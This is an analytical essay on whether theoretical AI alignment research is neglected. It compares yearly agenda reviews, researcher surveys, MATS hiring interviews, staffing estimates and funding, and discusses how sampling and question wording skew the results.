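The editors put MIRI's agent foundations programme in the graveyard in 2024 and noted that some of its researchers were continuing elsewhere. They also remarked that MIRI "is a policy org now". Losing its best-known institution is a serious change for a field this small, even though a new agent foundations entry appeared a year later. But the graveyard listing did not mean that the subject had been abandoned.

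The lists can also omit active agendas by accident. The 2023 list included Steve Byrnes, who studies how the human brain produces social and moral instincts, in the hope of building something similar into AI. The 2024 edition originally left him out. Byrnes commented that this was fine, since the editors couldn't cover everything, and linked to a review of his year's work. The editors then restored his entry. He had been working on the agenda throughout, but anyone comparing the original versions of the two lists would have thought it had ended.

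It helped that Byrnes reads the forum and that the editors already knew his work. Another commenter on the 2024 edition, who had no funding and was working on the foundations of game theory, also asked for a place in the accompanying spreadsheet, but the post has no entry for that project. The editors admit that they chose what to include by "vibes", meaning whether it seemed relevant to them, and they warned in 2025 that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence against its relevance. This is a reasonable way to make a useful list in a few weeks, but the editors can most easily miss the smallest and least connected agendas, which are the most important to find when looking for neglected approaches.

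### What the editors thought was neglected

The editors have occasionally said outright where they think more or fewer people are needed. In 2023 Leech wrote, with "low confidence", that mechanistic interpretability "probably has its share of people by now". This judgment is about adding more people to one of the most popular kinds of empirical research. In the entry on corrigibility, Leech praised the comments in an online discussion as extremely good but complained that none of the commenters were working on the subject. The same entry mentions a "neglected result" by a researcher called Holtman.

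The appendices also describe the neuroscience and biology approach as "cool but neglected". Some of AE Studio's respondents said the same about brain-like AGI a few months later, and the reviews list Byrnes's staff as one person in both 2023 and 2024. The low headcount and unprompted opinions from two sources make this approach one of the better-supported candidates for neglect. But the sources may not be independent, because many of the respondents probably read the review.

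The editors wrote little about theory in general. Leech introduced the 2023 section with the remark that theory "used to be all we could do", which fits Hubinger's view that theory mattered most before there were capable models to study. Leech gave the most ambitious programmes the heading "galaxy-brained end-to-end solutions". In 2024 the editors reported a continuing turn towards control instead of alignment.

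Commenters disagreed about what the shift to control meant. One thought researchers had given up on giving AI good values and were settling for something that would work only until models became smarter than people. Another saw control as a wider safety margin that would let people get useful alignment research out of increasingly capable models. If the second commenter is right, a researcher could move to control while still believing the theoretical problems need solving, perhaps with AI help. The shift in staff would then be weak evidence of how promising researchers consider theory.

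AE Studio's respondents had rated coverage as poor, but a commenter on *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* thought that alignment had plenty of different perspectives and lacked convergence between the people who held them. The commenter wrote that often it isn't even clear what they disagree about. On this view, working out whether two existing agendas contradict each other would add more than another unusual agenda. The reviews would probably not record that kind of conceptual research, because the 2024 editors note that listing by agenda excludes anything without a manifesto.

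### Maps that start from problems

A list of active agendas omits subjects that nobody works on, which limits its use for finding gaps. Labelling agendas with Dalrymple's problems partly solves this, because a problem stays on the list even if no agenda is labelled with it. A commenter had suggested a similar table in 2024.

*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), an earlier overview, has a table that lists the problem each group is working on, its approach and its approximate size. The entry for Truthful AI, for example, lists deception as the problem and about ten people on one project as the staff. This is more useful than a count alone, since readers can see whether a problem has two people working on it or 50. But the table is organized by group, so it leaves out problems that no group is working on.

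The 2024 paper by Anwar and colleagues, which supplied much of IAPS's list of 105 research areas, begins with open problems instead. This lets researchers name a gap before anyone has started to fill it. But Anwar and colleagues wrote about large language models, whereas Dalrymple was worried about superintelligence of any kind, so their lists make different subjects look neglected. A list of open problems also doesn't include the number of people working on each, so it can show that a question is unanswered but not that too few researchers are working on it.

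Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety links to 18 other maps, including the Singapore Consensus on research priorities and a request for proposals from Coefficient Giving. The request for proposals is probably the closest of these to a direct claim of neglect, because a funder has little reason to advertise for work it already gets enough of. The 2025 request offered $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety. It is good evidence of what one large funder wanted more of, though other funders and researchers might have chosen different areas.

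## How sampling and wording change the answer

None of the studies compared below asked specifically whether theory should get more effort than it does now.

| Study | Whom the researchers reached, and how | Answers | What they asked or recorded | Result for theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE Studio's questionnaire, 2024 | Anyone "associated with alignment", through forum posts | About 125 | How promising four groups of approaches are, how good the field's coverage is, and what it neglects | Lowest promise rating of the four groups |
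| O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 | 515 specialists, by direct invitation | 53 | How important each of 105 areas is, and what an extra $10 million would achieve there | All six areas in the main theory category in the lower half |
| FAR AI's interviews, 2023–24 | Senior people with varied opinions who were easy to contact | 17 | Which research would reduce existential risk most, and what mistakes the field had made | No count for agent foundations; at most four thought research had been too theoretical |
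| Poll by Justen and colleagues, 2023 | 54 experts whom event organisers knew | 19 | What the field needs and what is going badly | Several conceptual gaps, with no counts |
| Summit poll, 2026 | Leaders attending an invitation-only event | 59 public | Which risks and fields should get more resources | No figure for theory; technical research ranked tenth of 14 fields |
| Yearly reviews, 2023–25 | No respondents; editors searched papers and posts | None | Which agendas are active | Nine theory entries in 2025, down from 18, mostly because headings changed |

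Theory got low ratings where people rated it, but ratings also depend on who answers, how the list of approaches divides the field, and how the question is worded. The disputes over AE Studio's sample and the summit poll were mostly about who answered.

### Who answers

Suppose that theorists give theory an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 and everyone else gives it 2.8. If *p* is the theorists' share of the sample, the mean is

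$$4.5p + 2.8(1-p) = 2.8 + 1.7p$$

Theory therefore scores 2.97 if theorists are 10 per cent of the sample and 3.31 if they are 30 per cent. An approach that everyone rates 3.1 would rank above theory in the first sample and below it in the second, even though each group's opinions are the same in both.

Random sampling error rarely changes *p* that much. In a random sample of 125 people from a field with 10 per cent theorists, the theorists' share would usually be between 5 and 15 per cent, which changes the mean by less than 0.1 either way. Differences in response rates matter more. If 30 per cent of theorists and 10 per cent of everyone else reply to an invitation, theorists make up a quarter of the replies and the mean rises to about 3.2.

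Self-selection may have skewed an earlier forecasting survey, in which Müller and Bostrom asked people working in AI when machines would reach high-level intelligence, and 170 answered. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), specialists in artificial general intelligence were the most enthusiastic about taking part, and they might also be predisposed to expect it early. In AE Studio's sample, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, so the overall averages mostly reflect men's views. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the women seemed to hold meaningfully different views about the field's core aims, including whether alignment research requires an engineering background.

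The standard remedy is to weight the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. This requires knowing the shares, and nobody has an agreed list of alignment researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed a population that was easier to define. They invited AI researchers who had published in the previous year at any of six leading venues, and 2,778 people, or 15 per cent, took part. Because they had a list of everyone invited, they could compare participants with non-participants. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. AE Studio could not make this comparison because nobody knows who saw its forum posts and did not respond.

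Selecting respondents by their publications would work less well for alignment research, since theorists often post on forums and companies keep some of their work private. This method has become less accurate even for AI as a whole. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents AI Impacts' next survey in the series, for which the team sent 19,874 invitations. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those six venues.

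Survey authors who lack a population list can still publish theorists' answers separately from everyone else's, so readers can apply whatever weights they find plausible. In the example above, a reader who believes that theorists make up between 5 and 20 per cent of the field can conclude that the mean rating is between 2.89 and 3.14, which may be precise enough.

### Small fields have few voters

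Even with perfect sampling, an area with few researchers has few people to rate it highly. Take the invented field from earlier, with 35 researchers on evaluations, 30 on interpretability, 25 on oversight and 10 on theory. Suppose they all answer a survey and rate their own area 4.5 and every other area 2.8. The mean ratings are then 3.40 for evaluations, 3.31 for interpretability, 3.23 for oversight and 2.97 for theory.

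These ratings only rank the areas by size. Nobody thinks less of theory than of any other area outside their own. But a funder who followed the ratings would hire more people to work on evaluations, and those people would raise its rating in the next survey. Many of AE Studio's respondents cautioned more generally, in their written answers, that the ratings reflect only what current alignment researchers happen to think.

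This argument does not apply to every unpopular approach. People choose their work partly by how promising it seems, so a field may be small because many capable people considered it and decided against it. One way to distinguish the two cases is to look only at ratings from outsiders. If people outside theory rated it 2.0 and other unfamiliar areas 3.0, its size would not fully explain its low score. The outsiders might still be ill-informed, and someone who spent three years on theory and left would have a more useful opinion than someone who never tried it.

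### Broad and narrow categories

AE Studio's single rating for theory could depend on what people think "theory" means, and the detailed ratings from O'Brien and colleagues show by how much. The table below averages their promise scores (out of 25) under several definitions of theory. The last column shows where an area with that average would fall in their ranking.

| What "theory" includes | Areas | Average promise score | Approximate rank |
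|---|---|---|---|
| The mathematics of deep learning | 4 | 6.6 | 75th |
| Agent foundations, formal verification, control theory and related work | 6 | 10.7 | 62nd |
| Debate, eliciting latent knowledge, the theory of evaluation, and which values AI should have | 4 | 14.4 | 32nd |
| All of these | 14 | 10.6 | 62nd |

A respondent who thinks of debate when reading "theory" is rating an approach in the middle of the field, while one who thinks of loss landscapes is rating an approach close to the bottom. The combined average describes neither approach well, though it happens to be about right for agent foundations.

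A long list avoids this problem but leaves few raters for each item. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 125 ratings has a standard error of 0.09, compared with 0.41 for the mean of six. The larger error especially affects the top and bottom of a ranking. If raters as a whole considered all 76 ranked areas equally important, with a true average of 3.8, and six of them rated each area, the highest area would average about 4.8 and the lowest about 2.8 by chance alone. The actual importance averages range from 2.00 to 5.00, so chance could account for much of the spread.

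More respondents would help, but the field may not have enough people. If each person rates ten areas, getting 30 ratings for each of 105 areas would take 315 respondents, slightly more than 80,000 Hours' estimate of the whole field's size in 2022. A list of eight or ten areas that separates agent foundations from the mathematics of deep learning is more realistic.

### Rating one's own field

O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate only fields they knew, partly so that any bias towards a respondent's own field would be roughly equal across areas. If all raters inflate their scores by the same amount, the ranking stays roughly the same, but too many areas will pass any fixed threshold. The responses were anonymous, so the team could not check whether people had favoured their own research.

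Studies of grant review suggest that expertise biases ratings, though not always in the same direction. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were better informed about projects in their own area but also more biased in favour of those projects. The benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so replacing specialists with impartial outsiders could have made funding decisions worse. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which evaluators gave lower scores to medical research proposals closer to their own expertise.

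Specialists may see the flaws in a particular proposal more clearly while still thinking highly of their field. Respondents to the alignment surveys rated whole areas, so favouritism towards their own field seems the more likely problem in those surveys. This would have raised theory's scores more in the IAPS survey than in AE Studio's, where people rated theory whether or not they worked on it. Theory scored low in both surveys, so neither outsiders' ignorance nor specialists' harshness is likely to be the whole explanation.

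However, some of the people who rated embedded agency in the IAPS survey may also have been outsiders to agent foundations. The survey's theory category included formal verification and control theory, and an engineer who works on control theory may know little about embedded agency.

### The measured effect of wording

Surveys of AI researchers provide unusually good evidence that wording matters, because AI Impacts has repeated many of its questions since 2016. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others when all occupations would be "fully automatable", meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a collection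 of tasks.

The same gap appeared in every round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 figure for occupations as 122 years away, and the figures for the latest round come from Portfolio.

| Survey date | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
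| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has narrowed since 2022, mainly because both dates have moved closer to the present. In each of the last three rounds, respondents expected to wait roughly four times as long for occupations as for tasks. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 and still could not explain why the gap is so large.

Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the difference. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may also have taken automation to mean that employers would use the machines, although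 the question told them to ignore whether employers would do so. The difference may therefore come from other parts of the two sets of questions, as well as from the words "tasks" and "occupations."

A cleaner experiment in the same survey asked about the same event in two ways. Half the respondents estimated the probability that machines could do every task by given years, and the other half estimated the years by which that probability would reach given levels. The first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance in 34 years and the second group's in 17. The 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used both versions because earlier work had shown that they produce significantly different forecasts.

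Wording can even produce answers that are hard to reconcile. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the mean answer was 16.2 per cent. They asked others how likely this was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the mean was higher, at 19.4 per cent, even though losing control is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome. The difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance.

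Adding another example to the definition of AI safety research made no significant difference to how much respondents wanted society to prioritise the research. The example, which only some respondents saw, was about measuring and reducing bias in AI models.

That question is the closest thing in the survey to a question about neglect, because respondents compared the priority they wanted for AI safety research with its current priority. About 70 per cent wanted it to have more. Other questions covered the alignment problem, which the survey introduced as the danger that an advanced AI does exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Most respondents called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, and most thought it harder than other AI problems. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

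Part of the difference may come from the subject, since "AI safety research" also included policy research. But respondents could also ask for more safety research without giving anything up, whereas they had to compare alignment with other work to answer the question about value. Alignment researchers could easily answer the same way about theory, agreeing that it should get more attention but giving the next grant to something else.

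It is unclear how far the larger effects would carry over to surveys about neglected research. Dates decades away are extremely hard to estimate, whereas researchers probably have firmer opinions about work they see every week. AE Studio and IAPS each gave all their respondents the same wording, so their results can't show whether different wording would have changed the answers. IAPS did randomise the order of items. An obvious next test would be to vary the phrase about a two-year budget in IAPS's survey.

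### A better survey

A survey to measure neglect would start with a written rule for who counts as an alignment researcher. The rule could include everyone who wrote at least one of the works linked in the latest yearly review, plus current members of safety teams at AI companies and research nonprofits. Any rule will miss some people, but a written one can be criticised and reused by others. The organisers would invite everyone on the list, pay them for their time, and try harder to reach a random sample of those who did not reply. If these late respondents gave much the same answers as those who replied earlier, low participation would be less worrying.

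The main questions would be about shares of effort and a fixed sum of money. Each respondent would see a randomly chosen version of each question.

| Part of the survey | One version | Other version | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired shares | Divide all current researchers among the areas | Do the same after seeing estimates of the present division | Whether respondents misjudge how much work already exists |
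| Marginal question | Divide $20 million of new money | Move $20 million from some areas to others | Whether people want an area to grow only if nothing else shrinks |
| Deadline | Results within two years | Results within ten years | Whether a short deadline counts against theory |
| Categories | Theory as one area | Theory as three areas | Whether an area gets more simply by occupying more lines |

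People who divide a total among listed options tend towards an even split, so an area's share depends partly on how many of the options it covers. Someone who split the total evenly would give theory 12.5 per cent if it were one of eight options and 30 per cent if it were three of ten.

If respondents' desired shares for theory have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a survey needs about 63 people per version, or 126 in total, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. AE Studio reached roughly that many. If the computer assigns versions independently for each comparison, the same 126 people can be used for all four.

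Respondents would also say what they work on now, how they divide their time and what they worked on before. This is needed for more than checking bias. Suppose theorists want 30 per cent of the field's effort to go to theory and everyone else wants 8 per cent. If theorists make up a share *p* of the field, then *p* determines both the average share wanted and the actual share:

$$\text{neglect gap} = 0.30p + 0.08(1-p) - p = 0.08 - 0.78p$$

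If theorists make up 6 per cent of the field, the gap is +3.3 percentage points, so respondents on average want more theory. If they make up 15 per cent, the gap is −3.7 points, so respondents on average want less. The result switches from more to less at about 10 per cent, even though each respondent's opinion stays the same, so even a well-worded survey would need a reliable count of what researchers work on.

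## What alignment researchers actually work on

Whether alignment researchers want more or less theory can depend on how many of them are already theorists. Two sources from 2025 help to estimate that number. For most of the agendas in its yearly review, Arb Research estimated how many full-time equivalents work on each. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post, lists 70 organisations and the number of technical safety staff at each.

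### How many people work on theory

Arb Research's estimates are wide ranges, and six of the eight for theory are "1-10". The table below totals the low ends and the high ends separately under each heading.

| Heading in the 2025 review | Sum of low estimates | Sum of high estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 14 | 73 |
| Multi-agent work | 40 | 65 |
| Safety by construction, such as provably safe AI | 12 | 115 |
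| Making AI solve it | 20 | 80 |
| Interpretability | 384 | 934 |
| Evaluations | 361 | No upper limit |
| Iterative alignment (routine adjustment of models) | 500 | No upper limit |
| Other work on model behaviour and training | 311 | No upper limit |

A few agendas have no estimate, including agent foundations and debate.

The sums are not a reliable measure of the field's size. Even without iterative alignment, the low ends of the estimates add up to about 1,140 people, whereas *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 604 in all active technical organisations. Double counting probably explains much of the difference. Arb Research names the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda under five of its 14 interpretability agendas. It also lists the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 people for both "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability", so the two estimates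 may well cover the same people.

The proportions are more useful. Taking the highest figure for theory and the lowest for everything else, again leaving out iterative alignment, gives theory about 6 per cent of the total, or 7 per cent with the eight people named under agent foundations. The true share could be higher if double counting inflates the figure for interpretability more than the one for theory. But some people are double counted in theory too. Its nine entries name 41 different people, four of whom, including John Wentworth, appear twice.

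The list of organisations gives a lower figure. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what the post calls "an intuitive guess" for each organisation. The entries add up to 122 people at organisations labelled interpretability and 100 at those labelled evaluations. Three active agent foundations groups have eight people between them, and the Alignment Research Center, labelled theoretical research, has four. Those 12 people are 2 per cent of the 604.

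This list misses some theorists because it gives each organisation only one label. It counts all 50 people at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) under evaluations, although Arb Research puts five to ten people on AISI's asymptotic guarantees agenda. It also leaves out most independent researchers, such as Wentworth. The list seems to miss many empirical researchers at the big companies too. It gives Anthropic 40 people and Google DeepMind 30, but a commenter thought that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. Another commenter noticed that the author's estimates for past years keep going up, and inferred that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. The author attributed the revisions to a longer list of organisations and a cruder model of their growth, which explains the changes to old figures but doesn't rule out an undercount now.

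Theory made up between 2 and 7 per cent of the technical field in 2025, taking the 12 employees as a minimum and the 41 names as a rough maximum. A broader definition that included the five multi-agent agendas mainly about theory or values would add another 30 to 50 people and could take the share past 10 per cent. On the narrower definition, anyone who wanted a tenth of the field's effort to go to theory would be asking for a large increase, even if they rated theory poorly.

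Theory has also missed most of the field's recent growth. By the same author's estimates, the technical field doubled from about 300 people in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. Thirty of the organisations on the list date from 2023 or later, and they employ about 243 people. Only one of them, with a staff of one, works on agent foundations. MIRI closed its technical programme, which had about ten people, in 2024. Theory can still grow inside organisations with other labels, as it has at AISI, but the list contains no evidence that it has grown as fast as the field.

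### What AI companies publish

Many of the people these counts may miss work at AI companies, so the companies' publications are a useful check. In IAPS's 2024 review, Delaney, Guest and Williams examined safety publications from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They found few or no papers on safety by design or on the safety of many interacting AI systems, and did not expect the companies to gain much more reason to pursue either.

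Arb Research's newer list credits Anthropic with 21 outputs, Google DeepMind with 14, OpenAI with 13 and Meta with six. Most of the titles are about testing, monitoring, training or interpreting existing models. The companies also do some theory, usually related fairly directly to supervising or shaping those models. A DeepMind researcher and Geoffrey Irving, who now works at AISI, proposed a new version of debate. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, wrote an essay on giving AIs safe motivations. The review lists it under model specifications, the written rules and values that companies train their models to follow. DeepMind also has a working group on causal incentives, an area that the experts in the IAPS survey ranked 71st of 76.

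Publication counts don't include a company's unpublished research or measure how much more research it could afford. Safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of the staff at each of the five large companies in Arb Research's comparison, so a company could double its theoretical work with little effect on its total costs.

### Newcomers and employers

MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, originally for ten weeks of research. It has said that its applicants and mentors had much the same priorities as AE Studio's respondents, so newcomers don't seem to be unusually interested in theory when they arrive. MATS has also interviewed their potential employers.

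*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a MATS report by yams, Jones and colleagues, draws on interviews from early 2024 with 31 senior researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts. It divides researchers into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results. "Connectors" are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to current experiments, and "Amplifiers" are good at managing people and projects.

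Most Connectors can design and run experiments, so they are not the same as theorists. The report's examples include Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner, who both argued for empirical work in the FAR AI interviews. But an organisation that doesn't want Connectors is unlikely to want someone who does only theory.

Few organisations wanted Connectors, and one interviewee complained of "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas". Safety teams at the big AI companies had long backlogs of experiments and most wanted experienced Iterators to run them. Small nonprofits also wanted Iterators, because most had formed around one Connector's idea and had little use for a second person with a different one. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers. Academics valued Connectors more than the companies and small nonprofits did, though they too mainly wanted Iterators.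 Most organisations would have made an exception for a Connector with a strong record.

At the same time, many would-be Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes. yams and colleagues concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors for the jobs and grants available. This counts against the idea that conceptual research is short of people. It had plenty of applicants, though it may have lacked good people or places for them.

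MATS Research did another 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. Technical organisations still preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors who can create new research paradigms to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experimental work. MATS thought training people to set research agendas might do more good than training more people to work on existing ones.

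This is the clearest sign that employers expect conceptual skill to matter more, but it is a forecast and not yet an offer of work. Interviewees in 2024 disagreed about future needs, and MATS told a commenter that it had not formally checked how well the earlier report had held up. The new interviews also don't show that employers expect to need more agent foundations work, since the Connector they have in mind could be someone who invents a better way to test models for deception.

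### Stated views compared with staffing

The table below compares respondents' answers with Arb Research's staffing estimates. The first four rows follow AE Studio's groups as closely as the headings allow.

| Area | What respondents said | People in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding existing models | Highest promise rating from AE Studio's respondents | At least 745 |
| Controlling the AI | Second | At least 811 |
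| Making the AI solve it | Third | 20–80 |
| Theory | Lowest; main theory category in the lower half of the IAPS ranking | 14–73 |
| Brain-like AGI | Neglected, according to some of AE Studio's respondents | 1–5 |
| Human and machine learning compared | AE Studio's respondents wanted more work with cognitive scientists | 4 |
| Multi-agent work | IAPS advised funders to support it | 40–65 |
| The range of approaches as a whole | Poorly covered, according to AE Studio's respondents | No figure |

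Areas that researchers rated as more promising generally have more people working on them. The two highest-rated areas have hundreds of people each, and the two lowest-rated have a few dozen. The match is only rough, because the staffing ranges for theory and for "making the AI solve it" overlap almost completely, and AE Studio put provably safe systems under theory, which would add another 10 to 100 people. Some of the agreement may also arise because larger areas have more people to rate them highly.

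The research areas alignment researchers work in don't match what they say about coverage and gaps. Most of the field works on a few popular kinds of research, although AE Studio's respondents rated coverage as poor. Brain-like AGI is the best specific example of this mismatch. There is little sign that researchers say they admire theory but avoid working on it.

Calls for more effort sometimes concern areas that are already relatively large. IAPS described dangerous-capability evaluations as "undercapitalized", although capability evaluations are already one of the field's larger areas. Shallow Review estimates that AE Studio's programme of "neglected approaches" has 15 people, more than all the agent foundations and theory organisations on the field-growth list combined.

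Several findings would count against this reading:

- A proper count of AE Studio's written answers might show that many respondents named theory as neglected. Theory would then belong with the gaps, despite its low rating.
- A survey might find that researchers want theory to have more than its present 2 to 7 per cent. That is quite possible despite the low ratings.
- The people who complain about coverage might turn out to be the ones already working on unusual approaches. There would then be a disagreement between two groups, and nobody would be acting against their own stated views.

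The 2023 poll by Justen and colleagues counts somewhat against this reading, because experts named several conceptual gaps, though it is unknown how many agreed on each. The reading is therefore safer for agent foundations, which hardly anyone is on record as calling neglected, than for conceptual research in general.

### Money

Lack of funding may keep researchers out of neglected areas. Funders of independent researchers told yams and colleagues in 2024 that they had plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals on a few existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. In the same months, AE Studio's respondents complained about poor coverage. If these funders were typical, a researcher who responded to that complaint by proposing something new would have had a harder time getting a grant.

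Arb Research's lists of funders support the same conclusion. Only two of the nine theory entries name a funder, compared with all 12 evaluation entries. That difference is large enough to take seriously, although the editors may not have known who funded the other theory work. Their entry on reverse-engineering neural networks, which 100 to 200 people work on, names no funder either.

The learning-theoretic agenda, a theoretical approach, has four listed funders but only three people working on it. The funders are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving, AISI and ARIA (a British government agency that funds ambitious research). The grants may be small, but with four funders, a shortage of people able to do the work seems at least as likely as a shortage of money. The mathematics is hard, and a newcomer would have to learn a lot of it before contributing.

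AISI has also sought theorists through its Alignment Project, a grant programme that opened in mid-2025 and invited proposals from fields such as computational complexity, game theory and learning theory, as well as from experimental researchers. If money was the main obstacle, the number of people working on these subjects should rise noticeably once the grants begin. The 2025 review came out too early to show whether it did. The five to ten people working on asymptotic guarantees show that a funder can create theoretical jobs by hiring staff itself.

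A call like this tests only part of the funding explanation, because complexity theorists who study debate may get grants while people who study idealised agents do not. The results would also be hard to interpret if the money mainly attracted academics who relabelled their existing work.

### Jobs and mentors

There is better evidence for a shortage of jobs. Theory organisations would have 22 positions instead of 12 if MIRI's programme were still open, so that one closure removed nearly half of the positions. A theorist who lost one of these jobs had only a handful of other employers to try. According to the MATS interviews, most organisations outside this small group did not want conceptual researchers unless they were already well known.

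The number of jobs can't be the whole explanation, because it partly reflects what people in the field think is worth doing. Employers and funders read the same forums as everyone else in the field, and some presumably answered the same surveys. If they thought theory was promising and understaffed, they could create more positions.

MATS Research found in 2025 that the field's main constraint was a lack of senior researchers to supervise newcomers, even where there was money to hire them. Organisations responded by hiring people who needed little supervision and relied heavily on references from trusted colleagues.

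The shortage of mentors probably does more to preserve the current division of labour than to explain it. Suppose that a quarter of the staff in every area are senior and that each of them can take on one newcomer a year. Every area then grows by 25 per cent a year, so theory's share stays the same. But an area with 12 people has room for only three newcomers, while interpretability, with 122, has room for about 30, so an applicant with no strong preference will find roughly ten times as many openings there. A neglected area can't catch up unless its mentors each take on more people than mentors elsewhere do.

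Good supervision may also matter more for conceptual work. According to yams and colleagues, Connectors develop by arguing with a range of experienced people, most of whom have little time and work in places newcomers can't easily enter. Iterators can learn a lot from their experiments. A promising theorist in a city with no other alignment researchers is therefore at a greater disadvantage than a promising engineer there.

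### Slow results and prestige

Conceptual researchers often take a long time to produce anything useful, because they first have to learn and compare many ways of thinking about the problem. yams and colleagues contrast them with Iterators, who can contribute early and keep contributing as they improve. Some Connectors also build theories about superintelligence that no current experiment could test.

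This fits badly with how people enter the field. MATS Research reports that even three-month fellowships are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Some organisations nevertheless suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. Four weeks is usually long enough for an engineer to finish an experiment, but it may be too short for a theorist to discover that a question was badly posed.

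The evidence here comes from interviewers' summaries of what employers said. It shows that slow results make conceptual researchers harder to train and assess, but not that people who wanted to do theory chose something else for that reason.

The evidence on prestige is mixed. AE Studio and adamShimi both associated prestige with empirical work. But yams and colleagues write that having a complete theory of how AGI would cause a catastrophe seemed to be "high-status", and the large number of aspiring Connectors suggests that many newcomers found the role attractive. Perhaps researchers admire a few successful theorists but give little credit to people still trying to become theorists. That would explain both observations, but nobody has tested it.

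### Personal fit and leaving it to others

Someone can believe an area is neglected and still be right not to work on it. A machine-learning engineer who thinks alignment needs more neuroscience would probably do more good by staying an engineer and encouraging a neuroscientist to join the field.

When AE Studio's respondents asked for more cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists, they seem mostly to have meant that the field should recruit them, not that existing researchers should retrain. Progress on this kind of gap should therefore be judged by whether the field recruits from those disciplines, and existing researchers who stay in their current areas aren't ignoring their own advice.

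Others may hold back because they expect someone else to do the work, or think someone else should. If 100 researchers all believe an area needs five more people, each could still reasonably wait for a colleague with a better background or less to lose, and nobody would move into it.

Both explanations are plausible, but there is no direct evidence for either. None of the surveys or interviews reports asking people why they don't work on the areas they call neglected. One more question would have helped a good deal, particularly if it had listed money, jobs, supervision and suitability as separate answers.

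### Following the same people over time

No published study appears to have asked alignment researchers what was neglected and then tracked what those same people worked on next. The comparisons above match one group's opinions with another group's work, sometimes more than a year later. Some respondents may have moved into areas they thought neglected while newcomers replaced them in the popular ones, which would leave the totals unchanged.

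AE Studio's published survey answers are anonymous, so outsiders can't track what its respondents later work on. But MATS asks applicants about their research interests and could compare their answers with the work they do two or three years later, including applicants it turned down. If those who wanted to do theory mostly applied for theoretical jobs and failed to get them, the obstacle would be a lack of funding or positions. If most never applied, it would be worth asking them why.
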